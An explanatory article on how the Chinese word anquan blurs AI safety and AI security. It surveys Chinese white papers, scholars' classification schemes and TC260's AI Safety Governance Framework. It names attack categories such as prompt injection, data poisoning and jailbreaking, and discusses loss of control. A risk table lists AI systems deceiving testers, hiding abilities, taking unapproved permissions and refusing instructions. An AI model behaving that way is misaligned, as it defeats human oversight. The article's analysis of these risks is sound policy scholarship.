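# AI security in China and how it differs from AI safety

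## Safety, security and the Chinese word anquan

AI security in China is a field of regulation, standard-setting and research that aims to prevent AI systems from doing harm, being compromised by attackers or producing material that the state forbids. Chinese officials and engineers call the field *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全). They use the same name for what English speakers call AI safety, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security".

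In English, "AI safety" has come to mean preventing harm that an AI system causes through its own failures or behaviour, without an attacker, while "AI security" means protecting AI systems, and what depends on them, from attack, theft and abuse. "AI for security", the use of AI for defence, mostly in cybersecurity, is a third activity. A Chinese ministry or laboratory can work on all three under the heading of anquan, and a foreign reader often cannot tell from the heading which kind of work is meant.

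Like Chinese, several European languages use one word for both safety and security: *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish, *segurança* in Portuguese and *säkerhet* in Swedish. The information-systems researcher Spiekermann writes that most languages do not separate the two.

### Two tests

Engineers separated safety from security long before anyone applied the words to AI. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes, for example, how nuclear negotiators dealt with safety (preventing accidents) and security (stopping malicious people) in separate treaties. There are two common ways to distinguish the terms.

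One way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University who wants Chinese engineers to adopt a separate word for security, takes this test from the dependability researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) cautions that it is not a complete definition. Qi and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their examples of safety problems are a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, a chatbot that produces toxic text and, as a more distant prospect, an AI system that has escaped human control. Their examples of security problems are the poisoning of training data and the extraction of confidential data from a finished model.

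The other test separates safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A resilient system keeps its confidentiality (outsiders cannot read protected information), its integrity (they cannot alter the system) and its availability (they cannot shut it down). A security problem therefore requires an adversary, an asset worth attacking and a vulnerability the adversary can use.

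Their example comes from cryptography. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob computes the checksum of what he received, and if the two numbers differ, he knows the message was garbled. This doesn't work against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for her altered version. Alice then needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. The damage to the message may be identical in both cases, but the remedies differ because Eve is deliberately trying to avoid detection.

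An attacker also changes how engineers assess risk. Safety engineers usually treat risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, and they can estimate the probability from past failures or testing. If a system fails on one input in a million, the failure is rare in ordinary use and occurs at a fairly stable rate. But as Qi and colleagues point out, an attacker who finds that input can supply it every time, which makes the failure certain. Security engineers therefore tend to reason from the worst case, and they take much less reassurance from a long record without accidents.

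### A driverless car under both tests

A driverless car may fail to notice a pedestrian because its cameras misread a shadow, even though no part has broken and nobody has interfered. This is a safety fault by both tests, because the harm runs from the car to the people around it and no one intended it. The car industry uses the term "safety of the intended functionality" for danger that arises from the limits of a system working as built.

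An attacker could get past the signature check on the same car's over-the-air updates and install software that changes a threshold in the perception system. The damage would be deliberate and come from outside the car, so this is a security problem by both tests.

The car then drives on, and with its altered threshold it fails to detect the pedestrian too. A security fault has caused the kind of harm that safety engineers work to prevent. Lin and colleagues describe the same chain of events, in which a hijacked vehicle crashes. Safety features can also create security risks. Remote diagnostic ports, emergency maintenance passwords and the update channel exist partly to keep a machine safe, but each gives an attacker another way in.

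Zhao uses the tampered update to argue that the missing distinction causes practical problems in Chinese. A carmaker may present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car has a safeguard for every hazard the engineers identified. The tampered update defeats that argument even if the hazard analysis was flawless. Zhao argues that if the review papers call both matters *anquan wenti* (安全问题, "anquan problems"), the reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough, and not ask for a threat model or for proof that the signature check works. This worry is plausible but hypothetical, since Zhao cites no review that went wrong in this way and grants that Chinese engineers know the difference and can explain it when they need to.

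The car is a convenient example because the two tests agree on it. They disagree on Alice's noisy line, where the surroundings damage the message without anyone intending it.

| | The system harms its surroundings | The surroundings harm the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody intends it** | A car misreads a shadow: safety on both tests | Noise garbles a message: security by direction, safety by intent |
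| **Somebody intends it** | A criminal has a working chatbot write malware: safety by direction, security by intent | An attacker installs a tampered update: security on both tests |

Most of the quarrels over wording concern misuse, in the lower left corner. The definition of AI security above counts abuse as a security matter, but the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under safety, as Lin and colleagues note with some regret. People also disagree about jailbreaking, which means talking a chatbot out of its restrictions. Some critics think it hardly matters that a jailbroken model will explain how to build a bomb, because the explanations are too naive to be of use. Qi and colleagues answer that the restriction was a property of the system and somebody broke it, which is a security failure whether or not the instructions are useful. They also admit that it is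 hard to say whether ordinary users who goad a chatbot into bad behaviour out of curiosity or for fun are adversaries.

English has separate words for safety and security, where Chinese uses *anquan* for both, but the English words are not used consistently either. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), written for engineers who deploy agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and other software), treats security as part of safety. Some security specialists instead treat AI safety as part of AI security. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Other industries had similar problems before AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies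 and overlaps between sectors.

### Anquan and its compounds

In everyday Chinese, *anquan* usually appears with another word that makes clear whether it means safety or security. The online dictionary Chinese Notes lists it in the words for seat belt, safety helmet and food safety, and also in those for homeland security and the United Nations Security Council. Technical and official Chinese has its own compounds.

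| Chinese | First part means | Usual English | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 网络安全 (*wangluo anquan*) | network | cybersecurity | networks and the systems connected to them |
| 信息安全 (*xinxi anquan*) | information | information security | confidentiality, integrity and availability of information |
| 数据安全 (*shuju anquan*) | data | data security | protection of data, the subject of a law of its own |
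| 内容安全 (*neirong anquan*) | content | content security | keeping illegal or politically forbidden material out of what a system produces |
| 功能安全 (*gongneng anquan*) | function | functional safety | dangerous failures of electrical and electronic control systems |
| 国家安全 (*guojia anquan*) | state, nation | national security, state security | the state and the Communist Party's rule |

Translators have settled on "safety" for only one of the six terms, functional *anquan*. The translations are also less consistent than they look in a table. Zhao points to three national standards for connected and electric vehicles that use *xinxi anquan* (information security) in their Chinese titles but "cybersecurity" in their English titles.

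National *anquan* is much broader than the English phrase "national security" suggests to most readers. *Security*, Hellström's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language, explains it as consolidating the Communist Party's hold on power and protecting it from threats at home and abroad. It covers political, military, economic and cultural security, as well as social stability.

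That breadth probably helps to explain the oddest item in the table. A chatbot that produces a forbidden political statement without being attacked has a safety fault by both of the engineers' tests, if it is a fault at all, because the output comes from the system and there is no attacker. Qi and colleagues accordingly file unintended toxic output under safety. Yet the usual English name for this item is "content security", and Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) groups it with cybersecurity under security, keeping "AI safety" for the question of human control over AI. Classifying it as security makes more sense if the aim is to protect public order rather than the chatbot.

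In *rengong zhineng anquan*, the words before *anquan* don't settle its meaning, since "artificial intelligence" goes equally well with "safety" or "security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and one of Qi's co-authors, told Sixth Tone that it is sometimes unclear which meaning is intended in a Chinese policy document or industry paper.

### How a translator's choice becomes an official title

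Four bodies appear again and again in Chinese documents on the subject:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the ministry responsible for the technology industry.
- TC260 is the national standards committee on cybersecurity, under the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), and it also writes the standards for AI.
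- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under MIIT.

English readers of Chinese work on AI depend on how translators render *anquan*, and translators differ. TC260 used "security" in its own English title for the draft national standard on basic requirements for generative AI services, which produce text or images on request. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which publishes many of the standard translations of Chinese AI documents, used "safety" instead. CSET explained in a note that it chose this word because the draft mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems, and only to a lesser degree deliberate abuse or sabotage.

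The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates its full title as "Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". The Chinese title uses *anquan* for both the "security" in "Cybersecurity" and "Safety".

For an earlier document, CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, the same translators had instead chosen "security" and used it wherever the choice was debatable. That document is mostly about the security of AI systems themselves. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a CAICT white paper also uses "security", although the passage on what AI *anquan* involves begins with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Few English-speaking specialists would call the concerns in that passage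 security concerns.

Translations of *anquan* have also varied inside China, as the name of TC260's general framework for AI risks shows. The committee released the first version on 9 September 2024, with an English text titled *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The state news agency's report that day, Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), used "security" instead. A year later, Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) used "safety". The Chinese name stayed the same throughout, including for the third version, which TC260 drew up under CAC's guidance and released on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The bilingual cover of SAC/TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates *anquan* as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the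 committee's name.

Officials also mix "safety" and "security" when speaking to foreigners. The day after that release, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of a "bottom line of security" and of AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" in the same sentence, as quoted in PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

An English title is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese document is about, and a change from "security" to "safety" between two translations need not reflect a change of policy. The contents are a better guide, though they will not always fit only one of the two English words. For example, the third version of the framework has an item on how robots and other machines with bodies perceive the world. In a single sentence of that item, SAC/TC260 lists both attacks (doctored inputs, sensor jamming and faked signals) and ordinary conditions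 (blocked views and sudden changes of light) as causes of perception errors.

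## How Chinese researchers define AI security

Chinese researchers have been dividing *rengong zhineng anquan* into categories since at least 2018, but they have not agreed on a single scheme. The first schemes were lists of risks that did not separate safety from security. Later writers separated the two, but not always in the same way. Several of them have also had trouble classifying loss of control, which means an AI system acting in ways people cannot stop or correct. These schemes come from research institutes, standards writers and individual scholars, and are separate from the risk categories the government has used since 2024.

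### Two early white papers

CAICT published a white paper on AI anquan in 2018, and DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) gives its central passages in English. CAICT divided the field into risks, applications and management. "Applications" meant AI for security in a broad sense: catching intruders and malware on networks, but also assessing credit, helping censors to review large volumes of content and monitoring public opinion. "Management" meant laws, standards, testing and trained staff. CAICT sorted the risks into six types:

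- **Cybersecurity:** flaws in networks and machine-learning software, back doors, and attacks that use AI.
- **Data:** biased training data, tampering and leaks of private information.
- **Algorithms:** faulty design, defective models and decisions that nobody can explain.
- **Information:** the use of AI to spread content, and the content that smart products themselves put out.
- **Society:** unemployment, damage to ethics and physical injury.
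- **The nation:** threats to military security and to the political system.

CAICT sorted these risks by what fails or is harmed, not by how the problem starts. It put biased training data, which is usually unintentional, in the same category as deliberate data tampering. The engineers' two tests, the direction of the harm and intent, would each separate them.

The six types do not include loss of control, even though CAICT introduced the subject with Asimov's laws of robotics. The word "controllable" appears repeatedly, but mostly in passages about China's control over its own supply of chips, sensors and basic algorithms.

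Nearly thirty organisations contributed to the white paper that TC260 issued in 2019 and CSET translated, including Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese arm of IBM. They defined an AI security risk as the possibility that a threat exploits a vulnerability in an AI asset and causes an incident. This is the usual definition in information security, and the first dangers on their list fit it well. An attacker can change an input in ways too small for a person to notice that make the model confidently wrong (an adversarial example). Researchers had done this to a road sign, which a detection system then mistook for a speed limit sign. Attackers can also add doctored examples to the training data (data poisoning), copy a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the replies (model stealing), or attack the ordinary software and hardware that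 the model runs on.

The list also includes dangers that can arise without an attacker. Training data cannot cover every situation, and a change of light or angle can cause a vision model to make errors. Neural networks show "emergence", meaning complex behaviour that arises from simple rules, and "autonomy", meaning that they organise what they learn without a programmer's help. Both properties make the networks' decisions hard to explain. A system that keeps learning after release may also become hard to predict. English-speaking specialists would classify most of these dangers as safety problems.

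A separate section covers abuse. It describes frauds in Zhejiang and Hubei in 2017, in which criminals used synthetic speech to pose as their victims' relatives. It also cites a draft international standard that distinguishes relying on AI too much ("misuse"), relying on it too little ("disuse") and building it without enough regard for its users ("abuse"). On that reading, AI security problems include disuse, such as a hospital ignoring a good diagnostic system.

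TC260 started from the three classic properties of a secure system (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and added others, including controllability, robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy. Most of the additions address a particular danger, such as biased algorithms (fairness) or black boxes (transparency). TC260 also included safety as part of security. Under robustness, it asks developers to minimise unintentional and accidental injuries, which is close to a definition of safety.

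In its 2019 white paper, TC260 used "controllability" to mean people's ability to control AI assets so that nobody abuses them, deliberately or otherwise. A system that resists its own operators would fit better under "autonomy", which the white paper lists as an algorithm problem, and under unpredictable behaviour, which it lists as an infrastructure problem. The white paper thus covered elements of loss of control but did not group them into one category.

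CAICT has since focused more on how AI differs from older computing. In 2018 it had grouped four of its six types together as risks to cyberspace. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Anquan Governance"), published in January 2026, it compared AI anquan with the older fields of network and data security (CAICT, 2026). It found that AI risks arise in more varied places, defences are still experimental, testing is harder and existing management rules fit AI badly. The comparison does not distinguish AI safety from AI security.

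### Fang Binxing's three parts

Fang Binxing, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, distinguishes AI security from AI safety. Fang's Chinese book on the subject, *人工智能安全*, came out in 2020, according to the references in a later book with the same title. The Chinese title uses one word, 安全, for both "security" and "safety". The English book, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, which Springer published in 2025, uses both English words and divides the field into "AI for security", "AI security" and "AI safety".

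AI for security is much the same as CAICT's "applications". AI security concerns weaknesses inside an AI system. *AI Security* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a chapter that Fang co-wrote, covers weaknesses in five places: data, framework, algorithm, model and operation. TC260's earlier examples fit these categories. Poisoned training data is a weakness in the data, and the bugs that Chinese security companies found in TensorFlow and Caffe, two software packages for building models, are weaknesses in the framework. AI safety concerns the harm that an AI system does to others.

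This distinction is similar to the English one but not quite the same. Lin and colleagues call something a security problem only if there is an adversary, while Gu and colleagues count any vulnerable component. A perception model that fails in fog has a weakness whether or not anybody exploits it, so Gu and colleagues would call this an AI security problem, and Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem. If a car using the model then hits somebody, the injury also belongs under AI safety in Fang's scheme. Fang's two terms seem mainly to describe a flaw inside the system and the damage outside it, rather than separate kinds of event, so a single accident can involve both.

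A foreign reader who takes Fang's "AI security" to mean only defence against attackers will therefore miss part of its meaning. Gu and colleagues also call this part of the field "intrinsic security". They apply the term to the weaknesses, but it is easily confused with "endogenous security", Wu Jiangxing's term for resistance to attack that comes from a system's architecture.

Fang also introduces the "artificial intelligence actant", or AIA. An actant is anything that acts, human or not, so an AIA is roughly an AI system that does things in the world rather than only answering questions. Fang analyses the security problems such a system could cause, describes ways to assess and detect them, and proposes a "safety hoop" to restrain it. The name may remind Chinese readers of the golden headband that controls the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*.

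The image of the hoop suggests a restraint that people fit from outside, whereas alignment means trying to train a model to pursue what people want in the first place. The image also suggests fairly clearly that loss of control belongs most naturally under AI safety, because an actant that breaks free of its hoop endangers other people.

Fang and colleagues do not always use their own terms consistently. In *The Future of AI Security*, Gu and Fang (2025) ask whether technical progress will solve AI security "problems" and how to prevent AI safety "threats", although "threat" is normally a security engineering term. This is only the wording of the chapter's short abstract, and translation may have influenced it.

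Another member of the same academy, Chen Zuoning, has a book with the same English title, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, but it makes no such division. It proposes solving "AI safety problems" with trusted computing, a technique by which a computer checks, starting from protected hardware, that nobody has altered its software. Most English-speaking engineers would call that a security measure. The chapters also cover driverless machines, network security and the safety of "strong AI" based on brain-inspired computing. The book uses both "safety" and "security" for anquan, and the choice between them seems to make little difference to the meaning.

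### Loss of control without a settled definition

Some Chinese researchers have written about loss of control without classifying it as either safety or security. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, considered AI that might match people at most tasks. They attributed the danger to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people could not control. They proposed assessing such a system by its capability, motives and behaviour. Their remedies included strictly limiting its basic values, deliberately choosing its motives and teaching it human values. English speakers would call nearly all of this AI safety, but the Chinese article uses the term anquan, and its English abstract uses "security risks".

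The journal ran that article in a series on *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) development, which means that China should have its own technology and control it. In the article's abstract, the same two words describe the danger that a *zizhu* (autonomous) machine mind might not be *kekong* (controllable). A search for "controllable AI" in Chinese documents will turn up both meanings.

The term "loss of control" still had no agreed definition by the end of 2025, according to Li Qiang, a scholar of military law. Li wrote the entry on the term in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li proposed that loss of control occurs when either an AI system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation.

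The second half of this definition is close to what English speakers mean, but the first half is much wider and, read literally, covers ordinary malfunctions. For example, a translation program that turns "left" into "right" has failed to do what people intended, but few would say that it is out of control.

Tsinghua CISS also includes under loss of control a form of misuse in which terrorists use a model to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. The state loses control of the knowledge, even though the model may be working perfectly and obeying its user. The Chinese word *shikong* (失控), like the English "loss of control", can refer to either the knowledge or the AI, but English-language work on AI safety usually reserves the phrase for the AI.

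Li's most original suggestion is to borrow two tests that international courts use to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. By analogy, a company that trains an AI agent and plans its work might have overall control without effective control of each step the agent takes. The analogy is attractive because it allows for degrees of control, but lawyers designed the tests to assign responsibility after the event. Engineers need a different kind of test to find out whether a shutdown command will work.

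Agreeing on such terms also matters for diplomacy. CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security since 2019, and participants saw a need for two parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. Brookings has kept adding to its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), most recently in January 2026.

Scholars of national security law can stretch anquan further still, to cover almost anything bad that AI could do. Weng (2025) wrote *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance") at the Central Party School, under a state-funded project on national security law. But the article's metaphor for what AI might do is the Chernobyl disaster, a safety engineer's example because it was an accident with no attacker. Weng's proposed safeguards include transparent algorithms, worst-case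 planning and redundant systems. Weng also wants institutions to stop AI's energy consumption and "ethical debt" from burdening later generations.

### Joint disciplines

One response to these overlaps is to stop separating safety from security and train people in both. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (Wu, Wang and Shi, 2026) uses "SS", for security and safety, throughout. Wu Chao's background is in safety science, which traditionally studies accidents and disasters. In 2025, Wu published an article on the theory of "macrosecurisafetyology".

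Wu and colleagues complain about a gap in university teaching and want three new disciplines to fill it. Many Chinese universities began enrolling students in AI degrees in 2019, but no undergraduate major covers the anquan side of AI. The nearest equivalent is a graduate specialism called Intelligent SS, which a national guide to graduate degrees placed within Safety Science and Engineering in January 2024.

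*Intelligent System SS* would study risks to the AI system itself, including unreliable chips, hijacked interfaces, polluted training data, external attacks and the collapse of whole systems. *SS Intelligence Engineering* would apply AI to protection in other fields, such as factories, cities, public health and disaster warning. *Intelligent Domain Risk Governance* would deal with AI's effects on society, including fraud, discrimination, deepfakes and the mass manipulation of opinion.

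The disciplines closely match Fang's three parts, although Wu and colleagues divide each of them by subject and keep safety and security together within it. Their best argument is that safety and security problems are connected. Security researchers must now ask whether the AI is trustworthy as well as whether intruders can get in, and they cannot answer that from one field alone. Someone trained in both would be useful in a case like the tampered car update, which begins as a break-in and ends as a road accident.

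The boundaries of the proposed disciplines are less convincing. Wu and colleagues distinguish Intelligent System SS from information security by arguing that information security covers external threats, while the new discipline covers internal problems such as design defects, biased data and black boxes. But they also list hijacking and external attack under the new discipline. They support the case for new disciplines with a chart of the rising number of publications on the subject, which shows interest in the topic but not that it needs its own departments.

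This scheme splits loss of control between Intelligent System SS, which covers keeping a system controllable during an attack or failure, and governance, which covers predicting and controlling AI's future risks. Their survey of earlier work cites a 2013 article by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox about how to keep a superintelligent system under control. It is oddly placed among studies of industrial accident prevention, such as the use of cameras to spot people entering dangerous areas without a helmet, which suggests that they were not thinking much about loss of control.

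### A separate word for security

By contrast, Zhao proposed in May 2026 that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and call security *anbao* (安保), or *anbaoxing* (安保性) when they mean a property of a system. *Anbao* is an existing word for guarding and protection. For example, it appears in the name of a body through which the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and Chinese companies coordinate the protection of people and projects.

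Part of the case for using two words is that some ideas are very hard to express with one. Engineers in Britain and elsewhere speak of "security-informed safety", meaning safety work that takes attacks into account. In Chinese this becomes something like "anquan-informed anquan". "Safety-security co-assurance", in which two teams check the two properties and coordinate their findings, becomes "anquan-anquan co-assurance". The slogan of security-informed safety is that a system that is not secure is not safe. Zhao reads this as a claim about how poor security can undermine an argument that a system is safe, and that claim is lost if both properties have the same name.

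Chinese also lacks a general word for security that excludes safety. It has *xinxi anquan* for information security and *wangluo anquan* for cybersecurity, but it is hard to say where physical protection, supply chains or the theft of a model's parameters belong. If *anbao* were the general term, they could all be grouped under it.

Zhao's deeper argument borrows from the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied how systems of classification shape institutions. Once a category is built into forms, databases and checklists, it affects what an organisation records and overlooks. On this view, the problem is paperwork that has no separate boxes for safety and security, rather than any confusion between the two among Chinese engineers. Somebody therefore has to explain the difference every time. In the example of the tampered update, reviewers check the hazard analysis but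 never ask for a threat model. Comparing the Chinese and English review files for the same model of car would be one way to test the argument.

Zhao therefore disagrees with the idea of joint disciplines, arguing that people must be able to tell two things apart before they can study how they interact. Zhao cites the engineers Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, who found that safety and security specialists differ in their procedures, information, language and professional outlook. Johnson and Kelly recommend that the two groups work fairly independently and exchange information at set points.

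Zhao answers three objections and considers the most serious to be that it is too late to change the term, because laws, standards, textbooks and professional qualifications already use *anquan* for security. Zhao would keep those names and introduce the new term in new papers, courses and glossaries, where authors can give it beside the official name. Zhao also argues that the more established the old usage is, the more damage its ambiguity does and the more urgent the change becomes.

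This answer only partly works. If the damage happens in templates and databases, a word used only in scholars' articles will not repair it, and Zhao leaves the official names in place where they matter most. For years, readers would find *xinxi anquan* in a standard and *xinxi anbao* in an article about that standard, and would have to learn that the two terms mean the same thing. Zhao accepts that the experiment could fail, and expects the word to fall out of use if it does not make communication easier.

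Another objection is that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term. Zhao replies that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" did not either, and that a word with public connotations suits a field that now includes hacked cars and attacks on infrastructure. These examples show that an odd-sounding word can become accepted, but they named things that were new to computing, while *anbao* would have to replace a term that everybody already uses. Zhao also rejects a rival candidate, *anfang* (安防), because it makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, though *anbao* has some of the same associations.

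The remaining objection is that safety and security are too closely connected to separate. Zhao answers this objection successfully. Causes, symptoms and treatments are also closely connected in medicine, but doctors still need a word for each. Saying that a security failure caused a safety failure makes the attack on the car easier to understand.

A new word will not settle the borderline cases, however. Zhao puts foreseeable misuse (*wuyong*, 误用, using a thing wrongly) under safety and abuse (*lanyong*, 滥用) under security. The Chinese terms are clearer here than Zhao's English version, which lists "misuse" under both. But a deepfake that a criminal makes with a working model is as hard to classify as malware from a working chatbot, because the intent suggests a security problem even though the direction of the harm suggests a safety one.

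Zhao's glossary also has no entry for *neirong anquan* (content security) and doesn't settle whether a chatbot's forbidden political statement is a failure of *anquan* or of *anbao*. A developer who adopted the proposal would have to decide. Zhao describes security as protecting social order, among other things, which might put such statements under *anbao*.

Loss of control would presumably remain *anquan*, because the harm comes from the system and needs no attacker. But Zhao is wary of "safe AI" as an abstract goal and, like Bloomfield and Rushby, asks whether people use AI safely in a particular system. They advise putting less trust in the AI component and surrounding it with monitors, external guards and simpler parts that engineers can vouch for. This approach resembles Fang's hoop in that both place safeguards around the AI.

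### Five risks in five schemes

The table compares where five risks fall in each scheme. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, and hallucination is a model's confident statement of something false. Both became common concerns only after the two white papers were published, so their places in those columns are inferences. "Probably" marks any placement that follows from a scheme's definitions but that its writers did not make themselves.

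The schemes are most consistent on data poisoning, where an attacker targets part of the AI system. They differ most on deepfakes, where the AI works as intended, and on loss of control, where there may be no attacker.

| Risk | CAICT, 2018 | TC260, 2019 | Fang | Wu and colleagues | Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection** | Probably cybersecurity or algorithm risk | Probably an attack on the AI system | Probably AI security | Probably Intelligent System SS | Security (*anbao*) |
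| **Data poisoning** | Data risk, as tampering | Attack that damages integrity | Probably AI security, under data | Intelligent System SS | Security (*anbao*) |
| **Hallucination** | Probably algorithm risk | Probably a danger in the algorithm | Probably AI security as a flaw, and AI safety once it harms someone | Probably Intelligent System SS | Probably safety (*anquan*) |
| **Deepfakes** | Probably information risk | Abuse | Probably AI safety | Intelligent Domain Risk Governance | Unclear |
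| **Loss of control** | No category | In pieces, under autonomy and unpredictable behaviour | Probably AI safety | Probably split between Intelligent System SS and governance | Probably safety (*anquan*) |

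## How the government's framework sorts AI risks

Chinese regulators work from their own list of risks, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, now in its third version. TC260 sorts the risks by where they arise: in the technology itself (inherent risks), in its use (application risks) or in its wider effects on society (derivative risks). Accidents and attacks appear under the same headings throughout, because TC260 does not sort risks by whether the harm is intended or whether it is done by an AI system or to one.

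### Who wrote it and what force it has

The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre were among the bodies that drafted version 3.0 for TC260 under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua. A Korean commentary in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's Chilling AI Risk Warning"), puts the total at 26 institutes, universities and companies. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) reported that the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, had worked with a similar group on version 2.0. The companies included Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment.

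The framework is non-binding guidance, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. Wen said this in a television interview that appears in English in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the Chinese text, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares the framework to a ruler.

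In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but companies can ignore this request, and no outside evaluator gains a legal right to watch the training. Companies' legal duties come from other rules, mainly those for generative AI services that they offer to the public in mainland China.

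This kind of guidance can quickly become binding, though. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer found that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October. They compare the framework with the voluntary one from NIST, the American standards institute, but expect China to turn its own into binding requirements much faster. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

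Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at a Chinese audience, which seems right. If it were mainly diplomacy, its categories would reveal little about domestic policy. TC260 does publish an official English text and call for international cooperation. But it released version 2.0 at China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations a week later, and the framework had already led to domestic standards. Version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, but this is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose, because TC260 has released every version at about the same time in September.

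In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, acknowledges that China still lacks several kinds of routine testing. These include tests for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's safeguards.

### How the three classes work

In version 3.0, SAC/TC260 derives the classes from three views of AI. The inherent risks are flaws in AI as a product of information technology, that is, in its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. The application risks come from mistaken, excessive or malicious use of AI as a tool. The derivative risks come from AI as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence. They are its effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and the possibility that it escapes human control.

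The Chinese words in "inherent risk" (内生安全) are also Wu Jiangxing's name for endogenous security, which is a defence rather than a risk.

The classes seem to form a chain from a flaw to an incident to a social consequence. For example, hallucination is an inherent risk, while a surgical robot injuring a patient because its model hallucinated is an application risk. Fang similarly distinguishes a weakness inside a system from the damage outside it.

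The tables below label TC260's items using the two tests from engineering, direction and intent. "Safety" or "security" means that both tests give that label. "Both" means that an item mixes accidents with attacks, or that the two tests give different labels, as they do for misuse. "Neither" means that the harm comes from the conduct of a company or government, rather than from anything an AI system does or has done to it. TC260 does not label its items this way, and some of the labels are debatable.

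### Inherent risks

| Inherent risk | What it covers | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Model:** hallucination | Output that is invented or does not fit the context | Safety |
| **Model:** unreliable safeguards | Poor alignment in training; safeguards that users can remove or bypass | Both |
| **Model:** injection attacks | Malicious instructions, adversarial examples, altered parameters, back doors | Security |
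| **Model:** unexpected behaviour | Taking permissions without approval, deceiving testers, hiding abilities, refusing instructions | Safety |
| **Algorithm:** poor explainability | Errors that nobody can trace or quickly correct | Safety |
| **Algorithm:** bias | Unfair results from bad data or from developers' preferences, deliberate or not | Both, mostly safety |
| **Algorithm:** weak robustness | Failure under changing conditions or malicious interference | Both |
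| **Data:** improper content | False or biased training material | Safety |
| **Data:** unclear sources | No records, or no check that the data is lawful | Neither |
| **Data:** poor labelling | Incomplete rules, untrained staff and mistakes | Safety |
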